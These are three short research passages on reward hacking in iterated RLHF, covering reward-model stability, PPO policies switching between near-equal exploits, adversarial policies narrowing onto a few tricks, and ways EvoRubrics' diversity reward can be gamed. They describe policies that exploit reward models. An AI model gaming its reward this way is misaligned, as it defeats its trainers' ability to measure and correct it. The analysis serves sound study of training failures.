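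Wolf and colleagues ask when a reward model in iterated RLHF would be stable, meaning that retraining it after the policy has optimised against it would produce the same reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that repeated retraining moves steadily towards a stable reward model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks this condition, because a tiny correction to the reward model can switch the policy from one exploit to another with a nearly equal score.

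Attackers trained by reinforcement learning also tend to settle on a few tricks, as Adv-RM's adversarial policy probably did. In the runs where Wolf and colleagues kept training the latest policy, its answers became less varied, and they give this as one reason the policy failed to recover. When a policy writes two nearly identical answers, annotators also have little to compare, so the next reward model learns less from the new labels.

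EvoRubrics rewards diversity only among the criteria within a single rubric. The rubric writer can therefore produce the same varied list for every question without losing any of this reward. The reward also doesn't depend on variety in the policy's answers, so the policy can settle on one trick while the rubrics still receive the full diversity reward.
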